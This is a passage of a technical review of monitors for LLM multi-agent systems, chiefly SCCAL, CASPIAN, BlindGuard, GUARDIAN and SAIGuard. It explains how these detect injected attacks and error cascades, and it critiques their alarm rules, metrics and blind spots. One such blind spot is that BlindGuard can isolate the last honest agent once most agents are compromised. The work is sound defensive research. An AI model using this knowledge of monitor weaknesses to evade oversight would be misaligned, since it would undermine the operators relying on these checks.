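A growing error might also change the shape of the communication network, such as by drawing some agents into a closed circle or making two groups depend on a single agent to pass messages between them. In March 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed a monitor called SCCAL to detect such changes. SCCAL learns from healthy runs how the messages and the network usually change together. In a live run, it predicts the next round and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. Unlike estimating the spreading threshold, using SCCAL doesn't require anyone to know which claim is false.

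### The curvature of a link

SCCAL describes the network's shape with Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which measures how much the neighbourhoods of two linked agents overlap. The simplest version treats every link as two-way and equally strong. Imagine a kilogram of sand in equal piles on the neighbours of agent *x*, and another kilogram in equal piles on the neighbours of agent *y*. The curvature of the link between *x* and *y* is

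κ(x, y) = 1 − W(x, y) / d(x, y),

where *W* is the least work that turns the first arrangement into the second. Moving a kilogram along one link takes one unit of work. The distance *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from *x* to *y*, which is 1 for direct neighbours.

Suppose *x* and *y* belong to a group of four agents who all exchange messages. The sand for *x* lies on *y* and the other two agents, with a third of a kilogram on each. The sand for *y* lies on *x* and the same two agents, in the same amounts. The piles on those two agents are already in place, so only the pile on *y* has to move to *x*, one link away. That takes 1/3 of a unit of work, so the curvature is 2/3.

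Now suppose *x* and *y* are linked hubs, and each has three other partners who talk to nobody else. Each hub has four neighbours, so each pile weighs a quarter of a kilogram. One pile moves from *y* to a partner of *y*, and another moves from a partner of *x* to *x*, each across one link. The remaining two piles must move from partners of *x* to partners of *y*, each across three links. The total work is 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 2, so the curvature of the bridge between the hubs is −1.

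*Ollivier's Ricci curvature, local clustering and curvature dimension inequalities on graphs* (Jost and Liu, 2011) connects curvature to triangles, which form when two linked agents are both linked to a third. The more triangles a link belongs to, the more the neighbourhoods of the agents at its ends overlap. In a fully connected group of *n* agents, every link has curvature (n − 2) / (n − 1). In a network without loops, a link's curvature is −2(1 − 1/p − 1/q), where *p* and *q* are the numbers of neighbours at its two ends, or 0 if the expression in brackets is negative.

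This formula gives 0 for every link in both a hub with four partners and a plain chain, although only the hub has feedback. Curvature therefore doesn't measure whether an error can sustain itself.

Luo and colleagues interpret strongly positive curvature as redundancy. Two agents that hear from the same neighbors receive the same information by several routes, which can create an echo chamber. They interpret strongly negative curvature as fragility, because everything that passes between two groups, including any error, has to cross one bridge.

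Domínguez-Monterroza, Jiménez-Martín and Mateos Caballero (2026) interpret positive curvature differently. In *Network geometry, topology, and spectral analysis in global stock markets*, they studied networks of 34 stock indices and took it as a sign of cohesion and resilience. Both interpretations are reasonable, because having several routes between two agents helps both corrections and false claims get through.

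### From messages to an alarm

In each round, SCCAL goes through five steps:

1. A text encoder turns each agent's latest message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. SCCAL gives the link from agent *i* to agent *j* a weight, which is the similarity between *i*'s current message and *j*'s previous one, multiplied by a score for how fluent *i*'s message is. It then removes links with low weights.
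3. It computes the curvature of every remaining link. The piles of sand are no longer equal, because a neighbour with a stronger link gets a larger share.
4. Two neural networks predict the next round. One predicts each agent's next embedding and takes curvature into account. The other predicts each link's next curvature from its present value, the difference in meaning between the two agents' messages, and the variation in curvature nearby.
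5. When the next round arrives, SCCAL combines the errors of both predictions into one score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

Luo and colleagues train the two networks only on healthy runs, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² + λ Σ |κᵢⱼ − κ̂ᵢⱼ|.

Here *y* is an embedding, *κ* is a curvature, a hat marks a prediction, and *λ* weights the curvature errors. The alarm threshold is chosen on separate runs and then kept fixed. To find the source of the trouble, an operator can look for the agents or links with the largest curvature errors.

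The two predictors use each other's data. Luo and colleagues call this coupling and consider it essential because a dense network is often healthy. During a brainstorm, for example, everyone reads and answers everyone else, and the curvature should rise. SCCAL should raise an alarm only when the network tightens in a way the content of the messages doesn't explain.

### What the simulations found

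Luo and colleagues tested SCCAL on a synthetic benchmark with about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs, each with 12 to 15 agents. For the risky runs, they took 21 types of risk from AEGIS 2.0, a catalogue of unsafe content, and introduced an agent or a disturbance that led the other agents towards a violation.

For each of three kinds of cascade, the researchers lined up the risky runs at the first explicit violation and averaged the signals in the rounds around it to see which signal moved first.

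| Kind of cascade | Change in the network | Start of the change before the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chamber | Curvature becomes more positive | 5–6 rounds |
| Hallucination cascade | Curvature becomes more strongly negative | 6–7 rounds |
| Broken roles or protocols | Abnormal feedback loops appear | About 4 rounds |

In the echo chambers, the output of a classifier for explicit violations stayed near its normal level until the violation itself.

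Curvature alone was a much less reliable alarm. On healthy but intensive collaboration, a monitor that used only curvature had a false positive rate of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the combined method. The worked examples suggest this is because normal group communication can also produce high curvature. Luo and colleagues illustrate an echo chamber with curvature above 0.3, but any three agents who all exchange messages already have a curvature of 0.5.

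They also removed one part of SCCAL at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version | AUROC | Average lead time in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCCAL | 0.88 | 9.8 |
| Without coupling | 0.81 | 7.1 |
| Without the part that models meaning | 0.79 | 6.7 |
| Without curvature | 0.75 | 4.9 |

These results support using curvature. Removing it halved SCCAL's lead time and reduced its accuracy more than any other removal did. Luo and colleagues write that removing the coupling did the most damage, but in their results it did the least.

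The table supports the claim that meaning and curvature work better together, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that early warning emerges only when a monitor measures both jointly. The version without curvature still warned almost five rounds ahead, and the version without the part that models meaning warned almost seven rounds ahead.

The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. Curvature began to change four to seven rounds before the violation, but the full method raised its alarm an average of 9.8 rounds before it. A typical alarm therefore came before the average curvature had visibly changed. Errors in predicting meaning might explain these early alarms, or the other types of risk might develop more slowly than the three in the time-lag analysis. Chance fluctuations that happened to come before a violation might also have set off some alarms.

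### A quiet period by design

Luo and colleagues required that the early messages in the risky runs contain no explicit violation and that the conversation resemble a normal one in content. They wanted to imitate cascades that existing filters miss, which is a sensible aim for a test of early warning.

However, the conditions partly determine the result, because they guarantee a period in which a filter for explicit violations cannot detect anything. The length of that period limits the lead time any monitor can achieve. The conditions also restrict what the agents say but not the network's shape. This gives a monitor of network shape an advantage it might not have in a natural failure, where the first sign could just as well be an unusual number or an expression of doubt.

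The comparison of signals has a similar problem. Its content signal is a classifier's estimate of the probability of an explicit violation, and round 0 is when the first explicit violation occurs, so the signal would almost inevitably rise around then. The comparison shows that curvature changes before a violation detector's output does, but not that it changes before every signal in the content. The version without curvature is a fairer comparison because it detects unexpected changes in meaning, and its alarms came well before the violation.

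Lining up only the runs that ended badly could also produce a misleading trend. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), a review of warning signs for sudden changes in ecosystems, cautions that studying only records that ended in a transition can create spurious upward trends in the indicators. Curvature may also rise in healthy conversations as the agents approach a decision. One could line up healthy runs at a comparable moment, such as the final answer, and check for the same rise.

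### How the method counts lead time

Luo and colleagues measure lead time to the first explicit violation. They ignore any alarm before the injection, the round in which they introduce the source of the trouble, arguing that such an alarm cannot be a response to it. They apply this rule to every method they compare.

The rule is fair, but it counts chance alarms after the injection as early warnings. Suppose the injection happens in round 5 and the violation in round 15. A monitor that ignores the conversation and raises an alarm with 10% probability in each round would warn before the violation in 65% of such runs. Its average lead time in those runs would be about 6.4 rounds.

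Applying the rule to every method doesn't remove this advantage, because monitors with more false alarms benefit more from the rule. With a false positive rate of 0.07, the combined method probably didn't raise most of its early alarms by chance. But if curvature alone raises an alarm in about a third of healthy collaborations, some of its early warnings in risky runs are probably coincidences.

The definition also does not apply to natural failures. Luo and colleagues tested SCCAL on some of these too, and describe them as containing no explicit violation. Such runs have no lead time under this definition, because the event the alarm should precede never happens. A lead time for them would have to be measured to some other event, and averaging it with the lead times from attacked runs would make no sense.

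### What the link weights measure

The weight of a link is the product of similarity and fluency. SCCAL derives fluency from perplexity, which measures how hard it was for a reference language model to predict the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely words. The formula for the weight is

wᵢⱼ = similarity(i, j) × exp(−perplexityᵢ).

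The fluency factor does not change how SCCAL divides an agent's sand among its neighbours, although it is meant to give fluent messages more influence, on the idea that they are more credible. The factor depends only on agent *i*, so all the links that leave this agent share it, and it cancels when SCCAL divides each link's weight by the sum of the weights. For example, if the similarities to two neighbours are 0.6 and 0.3, a fluency factor of 0.5 gives weights of 0.30 and 0.15, and a factor of 0.1 gives 0.06 and 0.03. The more similar neighbour gets two thirds of the sand in both cases.

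Fluency can still affect curvature by determining which links SCCAL removes, and this effect may be too strong. The fluency factor is about 0.0067 at a perplexity of 5 and 0.000045 at a perplexity of 10. With a single cut-off for all links, an agent with a perplexity of 10 would need about 150 times as much similarity to keep a link as an agent with a perplexity of 5. An agent that writes code or quotes unusual part numbers could disappear from the network, even if other agents rely on it heavily.

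Weights this small would also weaken the coupling. To predict an agent's next message, SCCAL gives each neighbour attention in proportion to exp(w × κ), with negative curvature κ treated as 0. At a perplexity of 5, the exponential lies between 1 and 1.007, so all neighbours get almost the same attention. Luo and colleagues write that this step suppresses redundant links, but the formula gives the most attention to links with high curvature, which are the redundant ones. Rescaling perplexity beforehand could make attention differ more between neighbours, but the formula would still favour redundant links.

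The other factor, similarity, can be high without influence, since two agents who work on the same spreadsheet will write similar messages even if neither has read the other's. The formula also compares *i*'s current message with *j*'s previous one, so a strong link from *i* to *j* may mean that *i* has followed *j* rather than influenced it.

Curvature depends partly on the content of the messages, because the links are based on similarity. If the agents turn to a shared topic, their messages become more alike, more links pass a fixed cut-off, and new triangles raise the curvature. Domínguez-Monterroza and colleagues avoid this in their stock-market networks by keeping only links whose correlation is at least the average for the period, so a general rise in correlation doesn't automatically make the network denser. With a similar rule, SCCAL could better distinguish a change in which agents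 resemble each other from a general rise in similarity.

Negative curvature also depends on the cut-off. If every agent has a link to every other, no sand has to travel more than one link, so the work is at most 1 and the curvature cannot fall below 0, whatever the weights. Curvature can become negative only after some links are removed.

Asai and Yamada (2026), in *Ollivier Ricci curvature on graphs obtained by removing edges from complete graphs*, calculated how curvature changes when a fully connected network loses links. They gave all links equal weight and removed them in three patterns: links that share no agent, several links of one agent, and links that form a closed loop. Curvature stayed at or above 0 in all three. For example, every link in a fully connected group of 12 agents has curvature 0.91. Removing six links that share no agent lowers this to 0.8. If one agent loses ten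 of its eleven links, its last link has curvature 0. A dense group the size of the one Luo and colleagues simulated would therefore have to lose links in some other pattern, or lose many more of them, before fragile bridges appeared.

Luo and colleagues describe hallucination cascades as errors that travel along one-way chains, and they report strongly negative curvature for them. But a plain chain has a curvature of 0, even when its links have a direction, because all the sand moves exactly one link. Negative values require branches, where an agent passes the error to several others who don't talk to each other, so perhaps the simulated chains had many branches. Luo and colleagues note that for this kind of cascade, the size of the change was more informative than its sign.

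No choice of weights would make the purchase of 105,000 casings easy to detect. Messages about it would have nearly the same embeddings as messages about the correct 10,500, because only one figure differs, so the part of SCCAL that models meaning would hardly help distinguish them.

### Evidence from other networks

No independent team appears to have repeated the SCCAL experiments. The paper's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, doesn't link to a model, dataset or demonstration. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not reproduce the delays, noise and human involvement of real systems.

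The closest outside test comes from finance, where Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GeomHerd*, used the same kind of curvature to predict herding, in which traders imitate each other instead of deciding independently. Their main test used a physics-inspired market model with 66 simulated traders. They linked two traders if the pair had taken the same action in more than half of the last 100 steps, and raised an alarm when the average of the positive curvatures rose. The test included 240 runs with strong imitation and 160 without it.

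The reported lead times are long, but the alarms barely distinguish herding runs from calm ones. At a cautious setting, the median alarm came 178 steps before the herding, but the monitor caught only 4% of the herding runs and raised false alarms in 7% of the calm ones. Its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. At a more sensitive setting, the median lead was 272 steps, and the monitor caught 52% of the herding runs but raised false alarms in 76% of the calm ones. Yang and colleagues tried 25 settings, and in every one the monitor raised alarms in a larger share of calm runs than herding runs.

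They attribute the low AUROC to the small number of alarms and prefer to judge the monitor by its lead time in the runs where it raised one. Their own comparison shows the weakness of that measure, because the longest median lead, 355 steps, came from an older statistic based on the balance of buying and selling, which raised an alarm in every run, including the calm ones.

When Yang and colleagues based the links in *GeomHerd* on cosine similarity, the measure that SCCAL uses to compare messages, the number of herding runs with an alarm fell from 11 of 90 to none. They compared sequences of trades, so the result may not carry over to embeddings of messages, but it shows that alarms can depend heavily on how a link is defined.

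In a model of flocking particles, curvature also separated orderly from disorderly flocks with an AUROC of 0.99, but this was measured when the particles had already aligned. The alarm calibrated on the market never went off in any of the 100 flocking runs, because flocks form much faster than market herds. Curvature can thus describe coordination very well and still fail as an early warning.

A fixed threshold may not suit even one system for long. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents drift naturally as they interact, which makes fixed baselines useless. SCCAL predicts each round from recent ones, so it can follow some drift, but its threshold and its learned representation of a healthy run don't change after training. If the agents' behavior shifts over several weeks, the prediction error could rise without a cascade.

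The evidence that negative curvature marks a harmful bottleneck is also mixed for graph neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers between the nodes of a network. Some researchers add or remove links in these networks to relieve bottlenecks. *Position* (2026) compared the curvature of the altered networks with their accuracy and found no apparent correlation. Agents that exchange text may behave differently, but this result is a reason to test whether low curvature harms them before treating it as a danger sign.

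Curvature is only one way to describe a network's shape. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) instead estimates how far a disturbance at one agent should travel. It starts from a matrix *P* that records what share of each agent's communication goes to each other agent, and adds up influence over paths of every length:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

With γ = 0.9, each additional step counts for 10% less. The spectral radius of *M* distinguishes networks with feedback from those without it. It is 1 for a one-way chain and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 for any network in which every agent can reach every other. A hub with four partners and a fully connected group therefore get the same value, although the threshold of Xie and colleagues can distinguish them. *M* describes only which agents write to which, so its spectral radius stays the same during a cascade unless those links change.

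A network's layout may be more useful for diagnosis than for warning. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared four types of layout with the kinds of failure that annotators had marked in recorded runs, and found a clear relationship (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). In layered pipelines, agents disproportionately withheld information or ignored what they received, and facts got lost on the way forward. In networks with a central hub, verification failures were more common than expected. A judge model then uses the layout and the record of the run to identify what went wrong. An operator could also use these patterns to decide in advance what to check, such as whether the output of a pipeline's last stage matches the original data. But the layout is the same in successful runs, so it cannot show by itself that a particular run is failing.

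## Injected attacks: warning signs in who influences whom

Two agents may be able to write to each other throughout a task but influence each other in only a few rounds. The layout of the network doesn't show this, and SCCAL's similarity-based link weights capture it poorly. CASPIAN, a monitor from May 2026, is meant to measure influence directly. In each round it estimates how strongly each agent affects every other, reduces these estimates to a few numbers, and raises an alarm if the numbers change in a certain way. Unlike SCCAL, it needs no training on healthy runs.

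### Estimating influence

CASPIAN builds on transfer entropy, which measures how much one process helps to predict another. In this sense, agent *i* influences agent *j* if *j*'s behaviour is easier to predict from *j*'s past and *i*'s activity together than from *j*'s past alone:

influence(i → j) = H(j now | j's past) − H(j now | j's past and i's activity).

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a reviewing agent's past suggests that it is equally likely to approve or reject a document, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the planning agent's message lets us predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the influence is 0.53 bits. If the reviewer approves 90% of documents whatever the planner writes, the influence is 0.

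CASPIAN makes this estimate for four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and execution. The execution channel contains only non-text data, such as response times, the amount of output and error reports. For each link and channel, CASPIAN converts both agents' activity into lists of numbers and predicts the receiver's activity from a running average of its earlier activity. It then measures how closely the sender's activity is associated with the prediction error. It adds up the results across channels and enters the totals in a matrix with one row per sender and one column per receiver. This requires no extra calls to a language model and added less than 1% to the running time in tests.

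Both the transfer entropy estimate and the extra channels seem to help. Replacing transfer entropy with the similarity between two agents' activity lowered CASPIAN's AUROC from 0.906 to 0.748. Keeping transfer entropy but using only the message channel lowered it to 0.806. An interaction graph built from messages alone would therefore miss a good part of the signal, at least in these attacks.

CASPIAN's measure is called conditional transfer entropy. Elsewhere, "conditional" usually means the calculation also accounts for third parties that might drive both agents, but CASPIAN's formula accounts only for the receiver's own past. This removes the effect of a shared instruction that stays the same throughout the run, but not the effect of new information. If a supplier's quote appears in a shared folder and two agents react to it in the same round, each will seem to influence the other. Liu's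 measure of influence had a similar problem in the coin-flip experiment.

Short runs are another difficulty. Ten rounds give at most ten observations of a link in each channel, and each observation is a whole list of numbers. In the purchase of 105,000 casings, each agent acts only once, so there is no past behaviour to compare with.

CASPIAN also discards any event between two agents that, by design, should not be able to reach each other. This reduces noise, but it would hide influence that travels through an unauthorised route, such as the shared network Wu and colleagues found between supposedly separate containers.

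### From a matrix to a warning sign

CASPIAN summarises the matrix with its two largest singular values. The largest, *σ₁*, is the strength of the dominant pattern of influence, from one combination of senders to one combination of receivers. The second, *σ₂*, is the strength of the next strongest pattern that is independent of the first.

In the simplest case, agent A influences B with strength 1.0, C influences D with strength 0.2, and there is no other influence. The singular values are then 1.0 and 0.2. CASPIAN tracks their total, which its designers treat as the energy of the interaction, and the normalised spectral gap

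g = (σ₁ − σ₂) / σ₁.

If the two strengths rise to 1.4 and 0.9 in the next round, the total grows 1.9-fold, from 1.2 to 2.3, and the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.36.

The designers interpret this combination as a cascade forming. They take the growing total to mean that the agents are amplifying something, and the shrinking gap to mean that other routes of influence have become nearly as strong as the once-dominant one and are now coupled to it.

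The example doesn't support the last part of this interpretation, because A and B never interact with C and D. Two unrelated conversations that become more active at the same time can produce the same numbers as a cascade. The table compares this case with two others, using values not yet adjusted for how many links each agent has.

| Pattern of influence | σ₁ | σ₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs, first round | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
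| Two separate pairs, next round | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| One agent influences four others (0.5 each) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same agent, with twice the influence | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-way chain of five agents (0.5 per link) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that influences everyone directly leaves the gap at 1, however strong its influence becomes. The gap shrinks only when other agents begin to exert influence too. That delay could be harmful if the compromised agent is a supervisor, since Xie and colleagues found that an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent in LangGraph.

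A chain has the opposite problem, because if all its links are equally strong, the gap starts at 0 and cannot shrink. Its singular values do reflect influence that only moves forward, though, which its spectral radius cannot.

### What happened in attacked runs

The evaluation of CASPIAN used 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained an attack and 169 were harmless. Each scenario ran in four agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), for a total of 2,908 recorded runs. All the failures were injected, so the results don't show how CASPIAN would respond to an accidental error.

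The designers lined up the attacked runs at the injection and averaged the gap in the following rounds.

| Type of attack | Fall in the gap | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation through messages | 59% | Gradual |
| Misuse of tools and memory | 74% | Influence grows first, then the gap drops in steps |
| Several agents acting together | 85% | Fast, with both changes almost at once |

The average gap stayed high in harmless runs. But the averages don't show how often the gap dipped within a single harmless run, and those dips would cause false alarms.

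Comparing successful and failed attacks is more informative. The two groups looked almost identical before the injection. Afterwards, the gap shrank in both, but it recovered within a few rounds when the attack failed and stayed small when it succeeded. Since both groups contained hostile input, the gap seems to reflect whether the agents took up the attack.

This result has two drawbacks for early warning. There was no sign of growing vulnerability before the injection, which fits a sudden shock better than a gradual approach to a tipping point. Successful and failed attacks also differed mainly in whether the gap recovered, so an operator would have to wait several rounds to tell them apart. By then, a persistently small gap may be a consequence of the successful attack rather than a warning of it.

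### The alarm rule

CASPIAN enters a watch state if the total rises, the gap shrinks and *σ₁* rises in the same round. It can then raise an alarm in two ways.

The first is immediate and requires two more tests. One looks for either a phase shift (a change in the ratio *σ₂/σ₁*) or a spread of influence across several channels. The other, the weak-link test, checks whether any path is strong enough to carry a cascade. It finds the path whose weakest link is strongest and compares that weakest link with an average that gives strong links more weight.

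If the immediate alarm doesn't go off, CASPIAN observes 1/*g* rounds, rounded up, starting with the current one. It then raises an alarm if the watch conditions held in at least half of those rounds and there was at least one phase shift or spread across channels.

Read literally, the extra tests for an immediate alarm add nothing. The phase-shift test passes whenever the ratio *σ₂/σ₁* changes from a value below 1. The gap is 1 − *σ₂/σ₁*, so it shrinks only when the ratio rises, and because the ratio can never exceed 1, it must have started below 1. Any shrinking of the gap therefore passes the test. The weak-link test also passes if a single link counts as a path, because the strongest link cannot be weaker than an average of all the links. Every watch state would then trigger an immediate alarm, making the observation period redundant.

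Such an alarm would go off very often. The watch conditions hold whenever both singular values rise and the second rises by a larger percentage. If the two values fluctuated at random, independently and by similar percentages, they would meet these conditions in about one round in eight. Over ten rounds, roughly three quarters of healthy runs would trigger an alarm.

The reported results suggest that the program is stricter than the formulas. With a fixed observation period of three rounds, CASPIAN caught 72% of attacks within five rounds, compared with 65% when the period was ten. The length of the period couldn't matter if every watch state triggered an immediate alarm. Removing the weak-link test also changed the results, so that test must sometimes fail, perhaps because the program ignores paths with only one link. Someone who rebuilt CASPIAN from the formulas could end up with a much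 more sensitive monitor than the one its designers tested.

The slower rule also has a problem, because its observation period is longest when the gap is smallest, which is when the designers consider the danger greatest. A gap of 0.36 requires three rounds. If a coordinated attack reduced the gap by 85%, from 0.80 to 0.12, the period would be nine rounds. The gap would also have to keep shrinking in at least five of those nine, although after a sudden collapse it has little room left to shrink. Detecting a fast cascade would therefore depend almost entirely on the immediate alarm.

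### What counts as early

CASPIAN's early-detection score, the share of attacks that trigger an alarm within five rounds of the injection, was 74% across all settings. This score differs from lead time, which is the number of rounds by which the alarm precedes the violation. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in round 3, an agent makes a forbidden tool call in round 4, and the alarm comes in round 7. The attack counts as detected early, but the lead time is minus three rounds.

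Like SCCAL's lead times, the score counts alarms that are right by chance, so an alarm that went off at random in 10% of rounds would score 41%. Correcting for this would require the same alarm's false positive rate, but the reported false positives are for a different measure, which uses the strongest sign of a cascade anywhere in the complete run.

For message-based TAMAS attacks in LLM Debate, the live alarm caught 79% of attacks within five rounds. The complete-run measure, set to a false positive rate of 5%, caught only 76% despite using data from the whole run. The live alarm probably flags more than 5% of healthy runs, which would explain the discrepancy.

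Some of the shares are also hard to explain as simple counts. TAMAS has 100 scenarios with message-based attacks, so there should be 100 such runs in AutoGen. But the early-detection score for this group is 78.1%, which can't be a count out of 100. The score may be an average over repeated runs, or some runs may have been left out.

### Naming the agents responsible

After an alarm, CASPIAN assigns three roles. The origin is the agent with the most outgoing influence when the watch state began. The amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, and the bridge has the highest product of the two. For the last two roles, CASPIAN adds up the values over all rounds from the start of the watch state to the alarm. The table shows an example with a single round.

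| Agent | Outgoing | Incoming | Ratio | Product | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.24 | Origin |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 | Amplifier |
| R | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.56 | Bridge |

The product is a sensible way to find a bridge, since it is high only for an agent that both receives and passes on a lot of influence. The ratio is a less convincing way to find an amplifier, because it can be high for an agent that hardly affects anyone. A fourth agent with an outgoing influence of 0.1 and an incoming influence of 0.01 would have a ratio of 10 and replace Q as the amplifier.

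The designers checked the roles CASPIAN assigned against correct answers derived from the attack scripts and execution logs. Depending on the benchmark and framework, CASPIAN correctly identified the origin in 73–86% of successful cascades, the amplifier in 69–81%, and the bridge in 65–73%. It was least accurate in LLM Debate, where influence takes many routes. It took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 rounds from the start of the cascade to identify the roles. This is accurate enough to tell an investigator where to look first, but an operator who automatically shut down the supposed origin would stop the wrong agent in 14–27% of cases.

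The designers also report that CASPIAN got all three roles right between 33% and 51% of the time. In all six combinations of benchmark and framework, this figure equals the product of the three separate accuracies, truncated to three decimals. For TAMAS in AutoGen, for instance, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 = 0.509. Real counts would be unlikely to match so exactly six times, even if the three kinds of error were independent. The joint figures seem to have been calculated from the separate accuracies, so they add no evidence about how often CASPIAN reconstructs a whole cascade correctly.

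### Looking for the agent that stands out

Three earlier methods score individual agents instead of the whole pattern of influence. All three combine an agent's messages with those of its neighbours, but they differ in how they learn what a compromised agent looks like.

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network to recognise attackers, using labelled conversations in which some agents had been told to mislead the others. At the end of each round, the network receives every agent's text and every exchange, and estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents, so they can still read messages but not send any.

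The drawback is that an operator needs examples of the attack beforehand. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu et al., 2025) found that G-Safeguard became much less accurate when it was trained on one type of attack and tested on another. BlindGuard's method trains only on healthy runs. It creates artificial attackers by shifting the embeddings of some healthy agents' messages in random directions. A neural network then learns to place the healthy agents close together and the altered ones far away. Its inputs are each agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages, and the average of the whole group's messages.

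In a live run, BlindGuard gives an agent a high anomaly score if its average similarity to the other agents is low. This works as long as most agents are sound. For example, say two agents that agree have a similarity of 0.9, and two that disagree have a similarity of 0.2. If one of five agents holds a false claim, its average similarity to the other four is 0.2, while each of the others averages 0.725. Once four of the five have adopted the claim, the remaining sound agent is the one that averages 0.2. BlindGuard would cut its links and remove the last source of correction. The same would happen to a reviewing agent that reopened the sales chart after the others had accepted 105,000 units.

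The tests also didn't require BlindGuard to determine how many agents were compromised. Each system contained exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard always flagged the three with the highest scores. In practice, usually no agents are compromised, and an operator doesn't know the number in advance.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adds time to the graph, with a separate node for each agent in each round and links from one round's messages to the agents who read them in the next. It compresses this history and then tries to reconstruct the latest messages and links. If it reconstructs an agent's messages or links badly, that agent doesn't fit the pattern so far. GUARDIAN excludes the agent with the largest error from later rounds. The formal definition also includes an error threshold, which is important because even a healthy group has an agent with the largest error.

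GUARDIAN needs no labelled attacks. It keeps learning during the run it monitors, so it can adapt to an unusual task but can also come to treat an early error as normal. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the number of agents with false claims never falls from one round to the next. That assumption failed in the chains of revising agents that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, where later agents removed some of the unsupported claims.

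These methods use the network but depend heavily on the text. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues, criticises earlier graph-based detectors for relying mainly on the overall meaning of sentences and missing the significance of individual words.

All three methods also need a suspicious message before they can act. Miao and colleagues say that BlindGuard cannot keep an attacker out of the system. It is meant to intervene after a compromised agent sends its first message and before that message spreads.

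### Testing a message before delivery

In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) move the check to just before delivery. They argue that isolating an agent after it has leaked private data is too late, and that removing an agent can also damage the group's work.

SAIGuard holds back a message and adds its embedding to a numerical description of the recipient's role, memory, tools and earlier interactions. A graph neural network then passes the change to the recipient's neighbours and on to their neighbours, with each step representing one round of communication. A second network, trained on healthy runs, reconstructs the result. SAIGuard flags the message if the reconstruction error is too large for any single agent or for the whole group.

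The threshold comes from the errors in healthy runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of an error from the median. If five healthy errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, the median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the threshold is about 6.4. If the largest error were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be the same, so a single odd run cannot make SAIGuard much less sensitive.

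When a flagged message comes from outside, SAIGuard blocks it. When someone has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again, so both agents can continue working.

Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a small experiment on six agents. They attacked one agent through a tool and compared the agents' numerical states with those in a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the state of the whole system changed by 52%. They interpret this difference as amplification through communication.

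The percentages may exaggerate the effect. If the system's state is the average of the agents' states, changing each agent's state by at most 3% can shift the average by only 3% of the typical size of an agent's state. That shift can amount to 52% of the average only if the average is less than 6% of the typical size, which happens when positive and negative values nearly cancel. The large percentage would then reflect a small starting value and wouldn't show that the attack had grown as it spread.

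The simulation also doesn't predict what the agents would write, because it passes numbers through a network without running the language models. It can't predict, for example, that a payment agent will mistake a colleague's confirmation for a manager's approval. In a test on poisoned documents, SAIGuard achieved an F1 score of 98.7%. (F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags.) Without the simulation, it still scored 96.0%, so it could recognise most of the harmful messages without estimating how they would spread.

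## Measured comparisons of content filters and interaction monitors

Most of SAIGuard's accuracy came from reading messages. Finding out whether this holds more generally requires testing content filters and interaction monitors on the same runs. Luo and colleagues compared SCCAL with three simpler monitors, and Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, compared their own monitor with eleven others. Both teams chose and ran the competitors themselves, so the quality of those competitors matters as much as the scores.

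### Content, curvature and both together

Luo and colleagues compared SCCAL with three other monitors on the same simulated runs. The content-only monitor classifies embeddings of the messages, and the curvature-only monitor uses statistics about the network's shape. The third, a graph neural network, takes the agent network and numerical features of each agent as input, but not curvature.

| Monitor | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, natural failures | Lead time in rounds, attacks | Lead time in rounds, natural failures |
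|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Graph neural network | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| SCCAL | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

SCCAL did best in every column. The content-only monitor also warned early of attacks, but it gave almost no warning of natural failures. This would be the best argument for interaction monitors, but the lead times for natural failures are unreliable because those runs contain no explicit violation to measure from.

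Comparing the graph neural network with the other two monitors helps show where SCCAL's improvement comes from. On natural failures, the graph network beat the content-only monitor by 0.15, and SCCAL added only another 0.06. On attacks, the graph network gained 0.04 and SCCAL added 0.13. Curvature therefore seems to matter most for attacks, while an ordinary network model captures most of the benefit on natural failures. In Luo and colleagues' results, the graph network's AUROC differs by only 0.02 between the two kinds of failure, and it warned more than seven rounds ahead of attacks, yet they call it reactive and write that its performance drops significantly on attacks.

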